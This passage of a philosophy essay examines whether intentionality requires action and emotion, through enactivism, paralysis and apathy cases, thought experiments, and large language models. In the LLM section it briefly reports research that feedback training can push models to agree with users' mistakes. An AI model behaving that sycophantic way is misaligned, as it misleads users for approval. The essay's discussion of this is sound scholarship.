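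Varela, Thompson and Rosch came close to Bickhard's view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that intentionality consists mainly in what a system takes its possibilities for action to be, and in whether the resulting situations fulfil them. Taking oneself to have a possibility that one lacks sounds much like a false representation. Bickhard accepts this and, unlike most enactivists, is willing to talk of internal representation. He agrees with them that the brain doesn't contain coded copies of the world, but he says they are wrong to conclude that it contains no representations, because they have ruled out only one kind.

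### Aiming without saying anything

Bickhard counts Hutto and Myin among those who reject all mental representation after refuting only some theories of it. They argue that when one thing reliably varies with another, as a tree's rings do with its age, neither gains content as a result. A scientific theory of basic minds must therefore either start from such relations, which cannot produce content, or assume a richer kind of information and leave content unexplained. Hutto and Myin conclude that basic minds have no content, only "Ur-intentionality", a directedness that comes from an organism's history of selection and involves nothing true or false.

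On this view, the frog's snap is directed at flies because its ancestors' interactions with flies explain why it snaps. When the frog snaps at a pellet, it doesn't take the pellet to be a fly. The snap misfires, as a mousetrap does when a twig springs it, but the frog has no state that is false.

Mann and Pain (2022) reply in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that Hutto and Myin ask for two things. One is that a state can be true or false. The other is intensionality (with an "s"), meaning that it matters *how* the state presents its object. For example, Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Mann and Pain argue that teleosemantics provides truth and falsity and doesn't need to provide intensionality. This seems fair, because a beaver's slap can be a false alarm even if there is no answer to whether it means "danger",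 "predator" or "dive".

Bickhard can answer that Hutto and Myin's dilemma doesn't apply to his account, because he never tried to derive content from information of that sort. They could still ask why a failed anticipation is *false* and not merely unsuccessful, like a key that won't turn in a lock. Bickhard has a good reply, since an indication exists before the action and may never lead to one. If a heron distracts a frog that is ready to eat a pellet, the frog never snaps, so no snap has failed. If something was nevertheless incorrect, it was the indication that there was something to eat.

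Radical enactivism gives Ellis little help with line (5), because on this view the difference between acting and reacting doesn't determine whether an animal's states are directed at something or have content. The tube-fed frog's reactions can be directed at something because it has the right ancestors. If line (5) is about content, it is true but for the wrong reason, since active animals also lack content until they master practices such as language.

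### Dennett's frog

Daniel Dennett thought that people in these disputes were looking for facts that don't exist. We can predict what something will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires and working out what it would be rational for it to do. He called the last of these the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, and there is no further fact about whether those beliefs are real.

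Dennett imagined a zoo that rescues frogs and feeds them by tossing pellets past them. Over many generations, the frogs that catch pellets best leave the most offspring. At the start, we would say that the frogs mistake pellets for flies, and at the end that they see pellets. Dennett saw no need for an exact moment when the content changed. That seems reasonable in the zoo case, though teleosemantic theorists can accept vague boundaries too.

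The intentional stance isn't very useful for predicting what frogs do. A frog that wanted to eat and believed it was surrounded by dead flies would eat them, but Lettvin's frogs starved. The rule "frogs snap at small dark moving things" predicts their behavior better and refers only to their design. The stance works better for the stung toad, whose refusal to eat robber flies makes sense if it takes them for bumblebees.

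Line (5) fails on Dennett's view, or at least it has nothing to do with where a system's behaviour starts. A system that only responds to inputs has beliefs if its responses are so varied and sensible that one can't practically predict them without attributing beliefs to it. Ellis would say that this describes what an observer finds convenient, not what the system is like. Dennett's answer to this objection was that the patterns that make the predictions succeed are real, whether or not anyone notices them.

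### Fear of a harmless dog

The same dispute divides philosophers of emotion. Jesse Prinz holds that an emotion is a perception of changes in one's own body. When a woman meets a snarling dog, her fear is her perception of changes such as her racing heart. But her fear is about the danger, not her heart. Prinz follows Dretske in saying that a mental representation is a state that learning or evolution has "set up to be set off" by something. Fear has the function of detecting danger, which it does through bodily changes, just as a fuel gauge detects petrol through the position of a float. If the dog is harmless, her fear misrepresents the situation. Alcohol or sad music can similarly produce sadness when there has been no loss.

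Prinz distinguishes what an emotion represents from the event that causes it. On his view, a widower's sadness represents loss in general, and is about his wife's death only in the sense that her death caused it. This makes his theory simpler, but it leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by saying an emotion is about something. The widower isn't sad about loss in general, and he could be wrong about *which* loss is troubling him.

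Hutto, in *Truly Enactive Emotion* (2012), keeps most of this theory but removes the content. He thinks that evolution may well have prepared people to respond to danger and loss, but that such a response doesn't represent anything as dangerous or lost. The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe had objected that Prinz's account fits smoke alarms as well as people, and so can't explain human emotion. Hutto answers that people differ from alarms in what they respond to and how they respond. He also distinguishes what it is like to be afraid, which consists in how a living creature responds, from what the fear is directed at, which depends on what prepared the creature to respond that way.

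Hufendiek (2016) argues in *Embodied Emotions* that Hutto's account leaves out too much. Hutto describes basic responses as ones that certain conditions reliably cause, that tend to produce certain effects, and that natural selection favoured for these reasons. The blink of an eye at an approaching hand fits this description. But people call fear of a harmless dog groundless, which they don't say of a blink. Emotions are also related to one another in ways that seem to involve content. Someone who thinks a friend stole his wallet is angry, and when he finds it under the car seat, he feels guilty for having blamed her. It is hard to describe that change without mentioning what he had believed.

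Hufendiek makes a related objection to Colombetti, who says that organisms create danger and loss through their interactions with the world. If a jealous man's own responses set the standard for his jealousy, it can't be groundless. Hufendiek thinks the standard must lie partly outside him. Danger is a relation between a creature and its surroundings, so a cliff edge is dangerous to a toddler who isn't afraid of it. Her objection applies to any view on which an error must be an error by the creature's own standards, and she seems to be right about jealousy.

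Hufendiek revises Prinz's theory, on which fear represents danger and a separate "valence marker" in the brain then registers the fear as something to have less of. It follows from his theory that someone could represent danger without any tendency to avoid it. She argues that an embodied theory ought to join the representation and the tendency. In her own account, the whole body's response represents something like a danger-to-be-avoided, so the motive is already part of the content.

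Her reason for calling such responses representations is similar to Ellis and Newton's. A squirrel that sees a tree as climbable anticipates a climb it hasn't begun. She thinks the tree's present features can't explain this anticipation without the history the squirrel and its ancestors have had with trees. An opponent could say this history has only left the squirrel disposed to climb. But the fear people feel when they remember or imagine an absent danger is harder to treat as a mere disposition to respond to what is present.

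If Hufendiek is right, emotions are about things in a way that involves motivation from the start, which supports part of Ellis's view. But her argument is only about emotions, so it doesn't show that a belief about Lisbon, or a frog's detection of a fly, has to be emotional to have content. And because she relies on evolutionary and personal history, Bickhard's objection to Millikan also applies to her account.

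### Does the error have to matter?

A person can be wrong about something even when nothing is at stake. A woman who guesses that a jar holds four hundred sweets is wrong if it holds six hundred, even if she doesn't care how many there are. Ellis can fairly reply that other things matter to the woman. This leaves open whether a system to which *nothing* matters could make errors of its own.

One could argue that a failed prediction is enough for an anticipation to be wrong about something. When someone's eyes move, the brain predicts how the image will shift and corrects itself if the image doesn't shift that way. The correction only requires comparing two signals and following a rule for reducing the difference. By this standard, a program that learns by predicting the next word of a text would also make errors of its own, at least while it was learning.

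It is hard to say what makes one state a prediction of another. Autumn follows summer and differs from it, but that doesn't make summer a mistaken prediction of autumn. Part of the answer is that the brain compares the two states and treats the mismatch as something to reduce, but this leaves open why a smaller mismatch is better than a larger one. Bickhard would say that it is better because the organism's survival now depends, in general, on getting such things right. Millikan would say that natural selection favoured the mechanism because it reduced mismatches that mattered to the organism's ancestors, even if they don't matter to the organism now.

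What is at stake for someone doesn't determine which of her anticipations are true. Suppose a tired walker expects a café round the next bend, keeps going because of it, and gets home just before a storm. There was no café, so her expectation was false, but it did her good. If she had doubted the café and stopped, she would have been right but got soaked. Motivation might explain why she can be wrong at all, but whether she is wrong depends on whether there is a café round the bend.

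An error can also belong to a system because it harms the system or because the system detects it, and either can happen without the other. The frog with a stomach full of pellets is harmed by errors it doesn't detect, while the brain that corrects for an eye movement detects an error that does the person no harm. Ellis's emphasis on motivation fits the frog better, and predictive processing fits the eye movement. If detecting and correcting a mismatch is sufficient for content, line (5) is false of any reactive system that predicts its inputs. If the system must also have something to lose, line (5) excludes such systems but not a bacterium that feels nothing, since the bacterium's survival is at stake whenever it swims.

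## Minds that cannot act and minds that do not care

If intentional states require action and emotion, no mind should lack either. Philosophers have imagined several minds that do, and drugs and brain damage have produced people who come close. What these cases show depends on when a mind is supposed to need action or emotion. A pianist must practise to learn a sonata and must practise now and then to keep it, but she still knows it while asleep. Similarly, a creature might have to act to acquire states about the world, to keep them, or to have them at a given moment. We can't learn whether acquiring them requires action by paralysing an adult, because she has been moving since before she was born.

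The pianist's knowledge is like the sleeping woman's belief about Lisbon. The philosopher Galen Strawson sets out an opposing view in *‘Mental’*, a chapter of his book *Mental Reality* (1994), that nothing in a dreamless sleeper has content until she has experiences again. But most of the people discussed below were awake, so their cases are relevant on either view.

### The volunteer who could not move

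In the 1940s anaesthetists began to use curare to relax patients' muscles during surgery, but they weren't sure whether it also dulled the mind. In 1947 an anaesthetist named Scott Smith let his colleagues give him about two and a half times the dose that stops a person breathing, while they kept him alive with artificial respiration. He became completely paralysed. Afterwards he said he had been fully conscious throughout, and he correctly reported what his colleagues had said and done to him, including the painful parts. His brain's electrical activity had stayed normal.

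This counted against the behaviourist John Watson's suggestion that thinking consists largely of tiny speech movements. It also refutes the idea that people must be moving to be conscious, or to have thoughts about what is going on around them.

Ellis doesn't hold either idea. Curare blocks signals where nerves meet muscles, so the volunteer's brain could still issue commands to move. In *Curious Emotions*, Ellis claims that conscious perception depends on starting an action command, which the brain may then inhibit. This claim is part of his general account of perception and wasn't invented to explain away paralysis.

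Commands to move affect perception even when nothing moves. In 1976 John Stevens and colleagues reported that when Stevens tried to look to one side while a drug was paralysing his eye muscles, the scene seemed to shift that way. This shows that a command can change where things appear to be, but not that Stevens needed one to see them.

### Locked in

People with locked-in syndrome can be paralysed for decades. The usual cause is a stroke in the front of the brainstem, which cuts the pathways from the brain to the face and limbs but spares blinking and up-and-down eye movements. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking his left eye to choose letters as an assistant recited the alphabet. He clearly had thoughts about many things, but blinking to choose a letter is also clearly an action.

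In complete locked-in syndrome, even the eyes stop obeying. Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) worked with a man in this condition who had motor neurone disease and electrodes implanted in his motor cortex. They first asked him to try to move, or to imagine moving, but couldn't get a reliable signal. They then played him a tone that rose and fell with the firing of his neurons. He learnt to control the tone and used it to choose letters, at about one a minute, and asked for particular foods and music. (A journal had retracted earlier work by two of the researchers, so it would be good to have the result confirmed by another group.)

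An enactivist can reply that paralysed people still have action imagery, and there is good evidence that some do. In 2012 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues described a woman who had been unable to speak or use her limbs since a brainstem stroke nearly 15 years earlier. She steered a robotic arm by imagining movements of her own arm, and used it to drink coffee from a bottle. But in 2008 Massimiliano Conson and colleagues reported that people with locked-in syndrome had particular trouble with tasks that normally involve imagining one's own hand moving. If their action imagery is poor, an enactivist would expect them to understand cups and doors less well, and there is no sign of this.

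The reply is therefore testable as long as it is about action imagery. It becomes much harder to test if the enactivist also counts directing attention as a kind of action, since paralysed people can still do that. Someone who hears a door slam usually attends to it, and Ellis would ordinarily call that a reaction. If all attending counts as action, a counterexample would require someone who was conscious while attending to nothing, and that person could probably not report it afterwards.

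### They once acted

Another reply is that everyone with locked-in syndrome used to act, and learnt what things are by acting on them. This is true, but anyone who makes this reply must give up the claim that a mind must be active whenever it has intentional states. Line (5), that a purely reactive system has no intentional states, would then apply only to systems that have never acted.

This weaker claim is still testable in principle. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, offer a partial test. James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer reported in 2002 that young children who had never walked because of the disease found hidden objects about as well as other children. It seems that children can learn where things are without walking among them. But these children, like the people born without arms, had acted in other ways. They could look around, reach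 a little and ask for things.

There is also little evidence that people must keep acting to keep their intentional states. Hochberg's patient still knew what coffee was after 15 years without lifting a cup. She could move her eyes, though, so her case shows only that people can keep such knowledge with very little movement.

### The Weather Watchers

Strawson's Weather Watchers, also from *Mental Reality*, are intelligent creatures on another planet who grow rooted to the ground and were never able to move. They take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and may long for sun or dread hail. But they cannot do anything about the weather or anything else, and are not disposed to try.

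Strawson was arguing against the view that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), action-based theories of this kind are the most widely held theories of desire. These theories are false if a Weather Watcher wants the sun to come out. Strawson instead connects desire with pleasure and displeasure. Like Newton, he also thinks that only a conscious being can have states about anything, so his story does not support the claim that an unconscious system could have intentional states.

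Strawson argues that we can't credit a thing with a disposition just because it would behave in a certain way after being turned into an agent. This is his answer to the objection that the Weather Watchers are disposed to act because they would chase the sun if they had legs. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, illustrates the point with his own disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals that make up his body would also applaud if someone arranged them into a copy of him, but the heap has no disposition to applaud now.

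Milligan thinks a further restriction is necessary. Gandhi might have committed murders if he had come to believe that murder was good, but it would be absurd to say that he was therefore disposed to murder. He was at most disposed to acquire that disposition. According to Milligan, Michael Smith (1998) dismissed such distinctions as quibbles in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*. The distinction matters here because without it, anyone who wants anything is automatically disposed to act, and no case could count against the action-based theory. Ellis would face the same problem if he said that a creature acts, in the relevant sense, whenever it *would* act in other circumstances.

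These restrictions don't make paralysed people Weather Watchers. Milligan points out that paralysed people keep their dispositions to act, which is part of why paralysis is so frustrating. Anyone without such dispositions would be among those who no longer try to do anything.

Ordinary people, like Weather Watchers, can have desires they can't act on. Milligan describes a man whose friend has just written a paper arguing that "Torter", a substance on a distant planet, is water. The man wants his friend to be right, so he wants Torter to be water. He doesn't care about Torter for its own sake and can't do anything to make it water, so premise (1) makes it hard to explain how he can have a desire about it. But he has the desire only because he is fond of his friend. The example therefore counts against the role that Ellis and Newton give to action, but fits rather well with the role they give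 to emotion.

### Whose interests are they?

Enactivists can also say that readers can imagine the Weather Watchers only because they attribute interests to them. On this view, readers picture a creature that feels the cold and wants to get away from it, but forget that it cannot get away from anything.

Strawson says that the Weather Watchers care about the weather, so their interests aren't hidden. A better version of the reply would start from what their caring consists in. If the Weather Watchers are living things that draw up water and mend their stems after hail, they are self-organising systems, with motivation in Ellis's sense. Ellis could then accept that they have minds. But he would then be counting as "action" something that every oak tree does, and the action in premises (1) and (2) would no longer resemble using a cup.

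If the Weather Watchers are instead more like crystals and do nothing to keep themselves going, Ellis would have to deny that they could think. Strawson could reply only that such thinkers seem possible, and Ellis could reasonably answer, as Millikan did about Swampman, that a theory of what minds are doesn't have to fit every case people can imagine. The Weather Watchers show that wanting isn't *by definition* a disposition to act, but they don't show that anything could have wants without ever having acted. They are also a possible counterexample to Bickhard's theory of error, because a Weather Watcher who expects a sunny day and gets hail seems to have been wrong, although it never had any interaction to anticipate.

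The third reply can't really be refuted if it is a claim about readers' imaginations. Whatever creature a philosopher describes, an enactivist can say that the description tacitly includes some interest. It would be more useful to deliberately remove the interests and see what is left of the mind.

### Vulcans and indifferent Weather Watchers

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines beings who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. He calls them Vulcans, after the species in *Star Trek*, though the Vulcans on television have emotions and suppress them. Chalmers's Vulcans see, hear and think, and can have serious intellectual and moral goals. He uses them to argue that a being can matter morally even if it can't suffer, since it would be monstrous to kill a planetful of Vulcans for a trivial benefit.

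If Vulcans are possible, neither consciousness nor having thoughts about things requires felt emotion. But a Vulcan who wants to finish a proof and notices that it is going badly has an emotion in Ellis's broad sense, which doesn't require feeling. Ellis could therefore accept that Vulcans are possible if he gave up the idea that conscious minds have to feel their motives.

Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, combines the two thought experiments. He agrees with Strawson that wanting isn't a disposition to act, but sees no better reason to think it is a disposition to feel pleasure. Strawson warns against generalising from the human case, but Roughley thinks Strawson does this himself when he ties desire to pleasure. So Roughley imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have lost the ability to act and to feel pleasure or displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and notice whether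 it meets them.

Roughley holds that to want something is to have an attitude one could express as "let it be the case that...". His example is a cleaner who knocks on an office door and, when asked what she wants, says she wants to empty the bin. She needn't expect any pleasure from emptying it or be bothered that it's full. This is convincing about the bin, but she presumably also wants to be paid, and would be bothered if she weren't.

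Even the Disaffected Weather Watchers have standards, so the weather still matters to them in a thin sense. Roughley says that they couldn't want anything without having beliefs, but that they could arguably have beliefs without wanting anything. That would leave room for a Weather Watcher that believed it was going to rain and had no attitude to the rain at all. Such a mind is easy to describe, but that doesn't show it is possible. It is the mind Ellis most needs to rule out, because it would have a state about rain and no motivation of any kind.

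### "Nothing mattered"

Some people with brain damage come close to indifference. In akinetic mutism, a person lies awake and often follows visitors with her eyes, but hardly moves or speaks, although she isn't paralysed. Hugh Cairns and colleagues named the condition in 1941, when they described a 14-year-old girl with a cyst deep in her brain. She recovered when they drained the cyst, but remembered nothing from the time she was mute. We can't tell from this whether she had been unconscious or had only failed to form memories.

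Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a more informative case in 1983. A woman had a stroke that damaged the inner surface of her left frontal lobe, and she stopped speaking. About a month later, when she had largely recovered, she said she had been able to follow her doctors' conversations. She hadn't replied because she had "nothing to say". Her mind had been "empty", and nothing had "mattered".

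If her report was accurate, she had conscious states about what her doctors were saying at a time when nothing seemed to matter to her. This counts against the claim that one must feel some concern at the moment of understanding something. It also supports premise (4), that emotion supplies and directs the motivation for action, because she stopped doing almost everything when things stopped mattering. Elliott Ross and Malcolm Stewart reported in 1981 that some of these patients improve with drugs that act on dopamine, which fits Panksepp's idea that a dopamine system keeps animals seeking.

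One person's memories after a serious stroke are uncertain evidence. She might have had faint interests that she later forgot, or understood little of what she heard. Ellis can also point out that her body was still regulating itself, and that emotion, as he defines it, need not be felt.

A related condition bears more directly on line (5). In 1984 Dominique Laplane and colleagues described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help start movements and thoughts. Left alone, they sat for hours doing nothing, without being bored, and said their minds were blank. But they answered questions sensibly and could do well on intelligence tests. They are about as close as a person can come to only responding to inputs, yet a patient who works out a sum because a doctor asked him to is certainly thinking about the sum.

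Ellis might say that the doctor's question gives the patient a motive, perhaps a slight wish to be polite. If any answer proves there was a motive, nothing could count against this claim, so testing it requires some other way to detect the motive. Robert Adam, Masud Husain and colleagues tried something like this in 2013 with a very apathetic man who had similar damage. In eye-movement tasks, the prospect of winning money affected him much less than it affected other people, until a dopamine drug made him more responsive. If patients like him understand a question but show no sign of caring about it, Ellis's reply fails.

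Some of these patients also seem to have experiences that nobody has prompted. Smaranda Leu-Semenescu, Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues (2013) woke 13 of them from REM sleep, and four reported dreams, which were short, ordinary and unemotional. Most people in the comparison group reported dreams, so losing their drive may well have left the patients with less to experience.

### Consciousness without affect, in part

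Marosan (2025), in *The Role of the Affective Sphere in the Emergence of Concrete Consciousness*, argues on phenomenological grounds that consciousness can't be concrete without emotion. By "concrete" consciousness he means the whole conscious life of an embodied creature, in which perceiving, feeling and thinking depend on one another. He follows Husserl in thinking that no mental function is concrete apart from this whole, so vision on its own would be only an abstraction. He concludes that sensory and emotional consciousness must have evolved together. Other researchers, including Peter Godfrey-Smith, think the two could have appeared separately.

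Describing experience carefully can show how closely feeling and perceiving fit together in people who have both, but it may not show what a creature with only one of them would be like. If "concrete" already means having all the parts, a mind without emotion fails to be concrete by definition. Marosan allows that a creature with highly developed senses might have experiences without affect, and denies only that these would amount to concrete consciousness. His argument therefore doesn't exclude a Vulcan with rather disjointed experiences.

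Marosan's practical point is harder to dismiss. An organism with nothing to motivate it would not look after itself and would soon die. People with akinetic mutism survive because others feed them. This suggests that evolution is unlikely to produce animals that don't care about anything, whether or not such animals could be conscious. Marosan applies the point to all living things, including bacteria, which he thinks evaluate their surroundings without being conscious. So in his view, things first gain meaning for an organism through evaluation, not consciousness, which is closer to a claim about intentionality.

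### Which versions of the thesis survive

| Case | Version it damages | Version it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Curare volunteer | A person must be moving to be conscious, or to have states about the world | A person must be able to start action commands |
| Locked-in syndrome | A person must keep using things to keep understanding them | A person must have acted at some time |
| Weather Watchers | Wanting something is, by definition, being disposed to act | In fact, nothing has intentional states without having acted |
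| Vulcans | Consciousness, by definition, includes felt emotion | Conscious minds need motives, which may be unfelt |
| Severe apathy | Every intentional state starts from the person's own motive at that moment | A person must have had motives at some time |
| Akinetic mutism | A person must feel that something matters in order to understand it at that moment | A person must have cared at some time, or must still have unfelt motives |

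The version that holds up best is that a creature must act and care in order to *acquire* intentional states, partly because nobody has found a good way to test it. Even a patient like S.M., whose amygdala was destroyed by a rare inherited disease, falls far short of providing a test. Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported in 2011 that she showed no fear in a haunted house, and that in a pet shop she held a snake and kept asking to touch the more dangerous ones. She knew that they could hurt her, so she had beliefs about danger without feeling afraid. But she had felt fear before the disease did its damage, since she remembered being terrified of a dog as a small child. She also still felt curiosity, which drew her to the snakes.

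A proper test of whether thoughts about the world require emotion would need someone who had never been afraid, curious, hungry or pleased. A baby like that wouldn't cry for milk or look at faces. If she also failed to learn what anything was, it would be hard to tell whether this was because she lacked emotion or because she had never looked at the world for long enough.

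## Machines: from input-output programs to agents

As far as anyone knows, no computer program has ever needed food or been afraid of anything. If a program could still have states about the world, caring wouldn't be necessary for intentionality, and showing this wouldn't require finding a baby without needs. People disagree about whether any program has such states. Machines also differ a good deal in how much they do besides respond to inputs, and Ellis and Newton's premises rule out such states in some machines more easily than in others.

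### A machine with every answer written down

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers have listed every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To make that side convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and repeats the process.

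Nobody could build this machine. If the person typing had only a thousand possible remarks at each of fifty turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10¹⁵⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument depends only on the number being finite.

Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compared it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces it. Hanoch Ben-Yami objected in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows it to be unintelligent.

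Block was writing about intelligence, but his machine is also about as close as one can get to a system that only responds to inputs. Line (5), that a purely reactive system has no intentional states, implies that none of the machine's states is about anything. That is probably right, but it hardly supports line (5), because rival theories can imply it too. The machine's sentences, like a map of Lisbon, are about things only because people made them that way. A computational theorist can add that nothing in the machine keeps track of Aunt Bertha's breakfast from one question to the next.

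Block also rejected the objection that every machine merely displays its designers' intelligence. He argued that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is her own even if her parents worked hard to produce it. Such a machine could still fall short of what Ellis requires, since it might work out its own answers without any motive to answer.

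### The man in the Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, applies even to programs that work out their answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle was responding to Roger Schank's group at Yale, who claimed that their program understood stories. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English, which serves as the program. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers so good that they think he speaks Chinese. Searle concludes that running the right program isn't enough to understand Chinese, because the man does that and still doesn't understand it.

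Newton accepts this and tries to say what the man lacks. She points out that he does understand something, because he reaches for the slips of paper, grasps them and knows what to do with them. But he has no idea what he could do with the things the symbols stand for.

Newton's diagnosis doesn't quite fit the man. Searle's example of a word the man wouldn't know is the Chinese for "hamburger", but the man has presumably eaten hamburgers and can easily imagine biting into one. If someone told him which character meant "hamburger", he would understand it immediately. So he has the action imagery and lacks only the link between the symbol and the food, which is a matter of reference. The diagnosis fits a computer running the same program better, because the computer has neither the imagery nor the link.

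Searle first presented the argument as one about understanding, but by 2010 he said it had shown that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this shift. Ellis and Newton's argument has the same ambiguity.

The systems reply is that the man is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". David Cole and others responded that this would be more like two minds in one head. If someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't give the man's own height or breakfast. That is a good reason not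 to rely on what the man understands, but it doesn't establish that anyone else understands Chinese, because the height and breakfast in the answers don't belong to any real person.

The robot reply, which comes closer to Newton's view, is that a computer could attach meaning to its symbols if it had a body with cameras and arms and could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle answered that the cameras would only send the man in the room more digits, which he would also process by rule. Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling digits may be the wrong sort of connection between a symbol and the world, but that this doesn't rule out others.

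Newton thinks a body does more than supply extra input. If the lights went out without warning, she says, she could still feel where her limbs were and start working out what had happened. Without any sense of a body, she thinks she would have nothing to start from and her conscious thinking would stop. Arms and cameras wouldn't be enough for Ellis, because a robot can have both and no motive for using them. Tom Ziemke suggested in 2016 that layers of bodily regulation in a robot might ground emotion and meaning, which is close to the robot reply that Ellis and Newton's theory requires.

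### Predicting the next word

Neither Block's machine nor the man in the room has to anticipate anything. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, begins its training by doing little else. The program splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. It then gives every possible next token a probability. A training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and slightly changes the program's settings to make that token more probable in future. The usual penalty is

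loss = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right token. If *p* was 0.5 the penalty is about 0.7, and if *p* was 0.01 it is about 4.6.

This is anticipation in the sense of expecting, but it is hard to see how it could be *motivated*. A high penalty changes the model but does not endanger it or deprive it of anything it needs. Engineers may later delete a model that predicts badly, which resembles natural selection and would interest a teleosemantic theorist, but until then it runs just as well as a good one.

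It is also unclear what a wrong prediction is wrong about. Suppose a training text says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A model that gave a high probability to "Canberra" and a low one to "Sydney" gets a high penalty because it mispredicted the text, although Canberra *is* the capital. After training, there is usually no correct next token to compare with the model's prediction. Software picks a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If a schoolgirl asks for the capital and the model outputs "Sydney", the answer is false, but the mistake has consequences only for her.

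Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some of these models nevertheless have internal states with meanings of their own. They start from Stevan Harnad's puzzle about whether anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. They distinguish referential grounding, the ability to pick out things in the world, from other kinds of grounding, such as having senses and a body. On their view, reference depends on the right causal history, and a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They find the best candidates among models that engineers have adjusted by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this further stage of training, people compare the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they prefer. If people prefer "Canberra" as the answer to a question about Australia's capital because it is true,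 then a fact about Australia, and not only facts about what people write, has helped to shape the model.

This directly challenges line (5), because it attributes intentionality to a program with no body and no needs. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that the program understands anything or has a mind. Their argument is weakened by the fact that people also prefer answers that merely sound right. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake to a correct one. The training may therefore have given the model the function of saying what is true or of saying what pleases raters, an ambiguity like the one between flies and small dark things in the frog's case.

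Models seem to contain information about the things that words refer to. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) could estimate the latitude and longitude of cities from activity inside a language model called Llama 2, so the model has something like a map with Lisbon on it. Unlike a paper map, the model might use this information to produce an answer, but showing that it does is harder than showing that the information is there.

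*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why referential grounding would matter if it isn't evidence of understanding, and whether a model could be just as successful without such grounding. The first question seems pressing only if reference and understanding must occur together. Newton's 1996 book distinguishes them, and a model could have reference without understanding.

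*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives a different account of how a model might refer to things. People's practice of referring has left traces in how words relate to one another, and training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside the model. The model's reference would then depend on people's. Much human reference also depends on other people's, since people today can talk about Julius Caesar only because others passed on his name. This suggests a weaker version of Ellis and Newton's view, that nothing can be referred to until it has mattered to *someone*, though not necessarily to the system now referring to it. This version would explain why Block's machine seems to talk about breakfast, but it requires giving up line (5).

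### Passive models and active ones

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston make a case against language models that is close to Ellis's. They grant that brains and language models both generate predictions. But an animal's predictions serve actions that keep it alive, and it has to control how those actions affect its senses. It constantly tests its best model by intervening in the world. A language model learns passively from text that others produced, so they argue that it lacks something essential to genuine understanding.

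Intervening matters because records of barometer readings and storms don't show whether one causes the other, whereas a child can push the needle down and see whether it rains. However, language models are trained on many accounts of what happened when other people intervened, and they can learn from these much as a student learns geology from a book. Passive learning can therefore include a good deal about causes, though a passive learner can't run new experiments to find out what nobody has recorded.

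Another critical paper, *Large Models of What?* (2024), points out that the engineers who build these models want language-like performance and aren't trying to explain how people use language, just as aircraft designers aren't doing zoology. That is a fair warning to psychologists, but aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so the comparison leaves open whether a model could refer to things by non-human means.

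Some writers think that language models are already active. *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs' minds*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that language models use "language affordances", the things one can do with words, and so are language users, like humans and parrots. This would be one way for a model to satisfy premise (1). A question does afford answering, and a model answers it. But knowing what one can do with the *word* "cup" is different from knowing what one can do with a cup. Newton needed this distinction for the man in the Chinese Room.

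Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest, arguing in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that models such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from what the models plainly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They reason that answering a question normally implies knowing something, and knowing it implies believing it. They reject the objection that a model is "just" predicting words, because a low-level description of a system doesn't rule out a higher-level one. One could equally call a person "just" a collection of cells. They set consciousness aside, so their claim concerns only intentional states.

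They are right about levels of description. Their starting point is less secure, because Block's machine also seems to answer questions, and only looking inside it shows that it knows nothing. Looking inside language models gives mixed results. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the models have internal representations of the world, but were less sure that they have the stable dispositions to act that wanting something seems to involve. This reverses the order in Ellis's account, where a creature's motives come first and it represents things by acting on them.

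### Agents and borrowed goals

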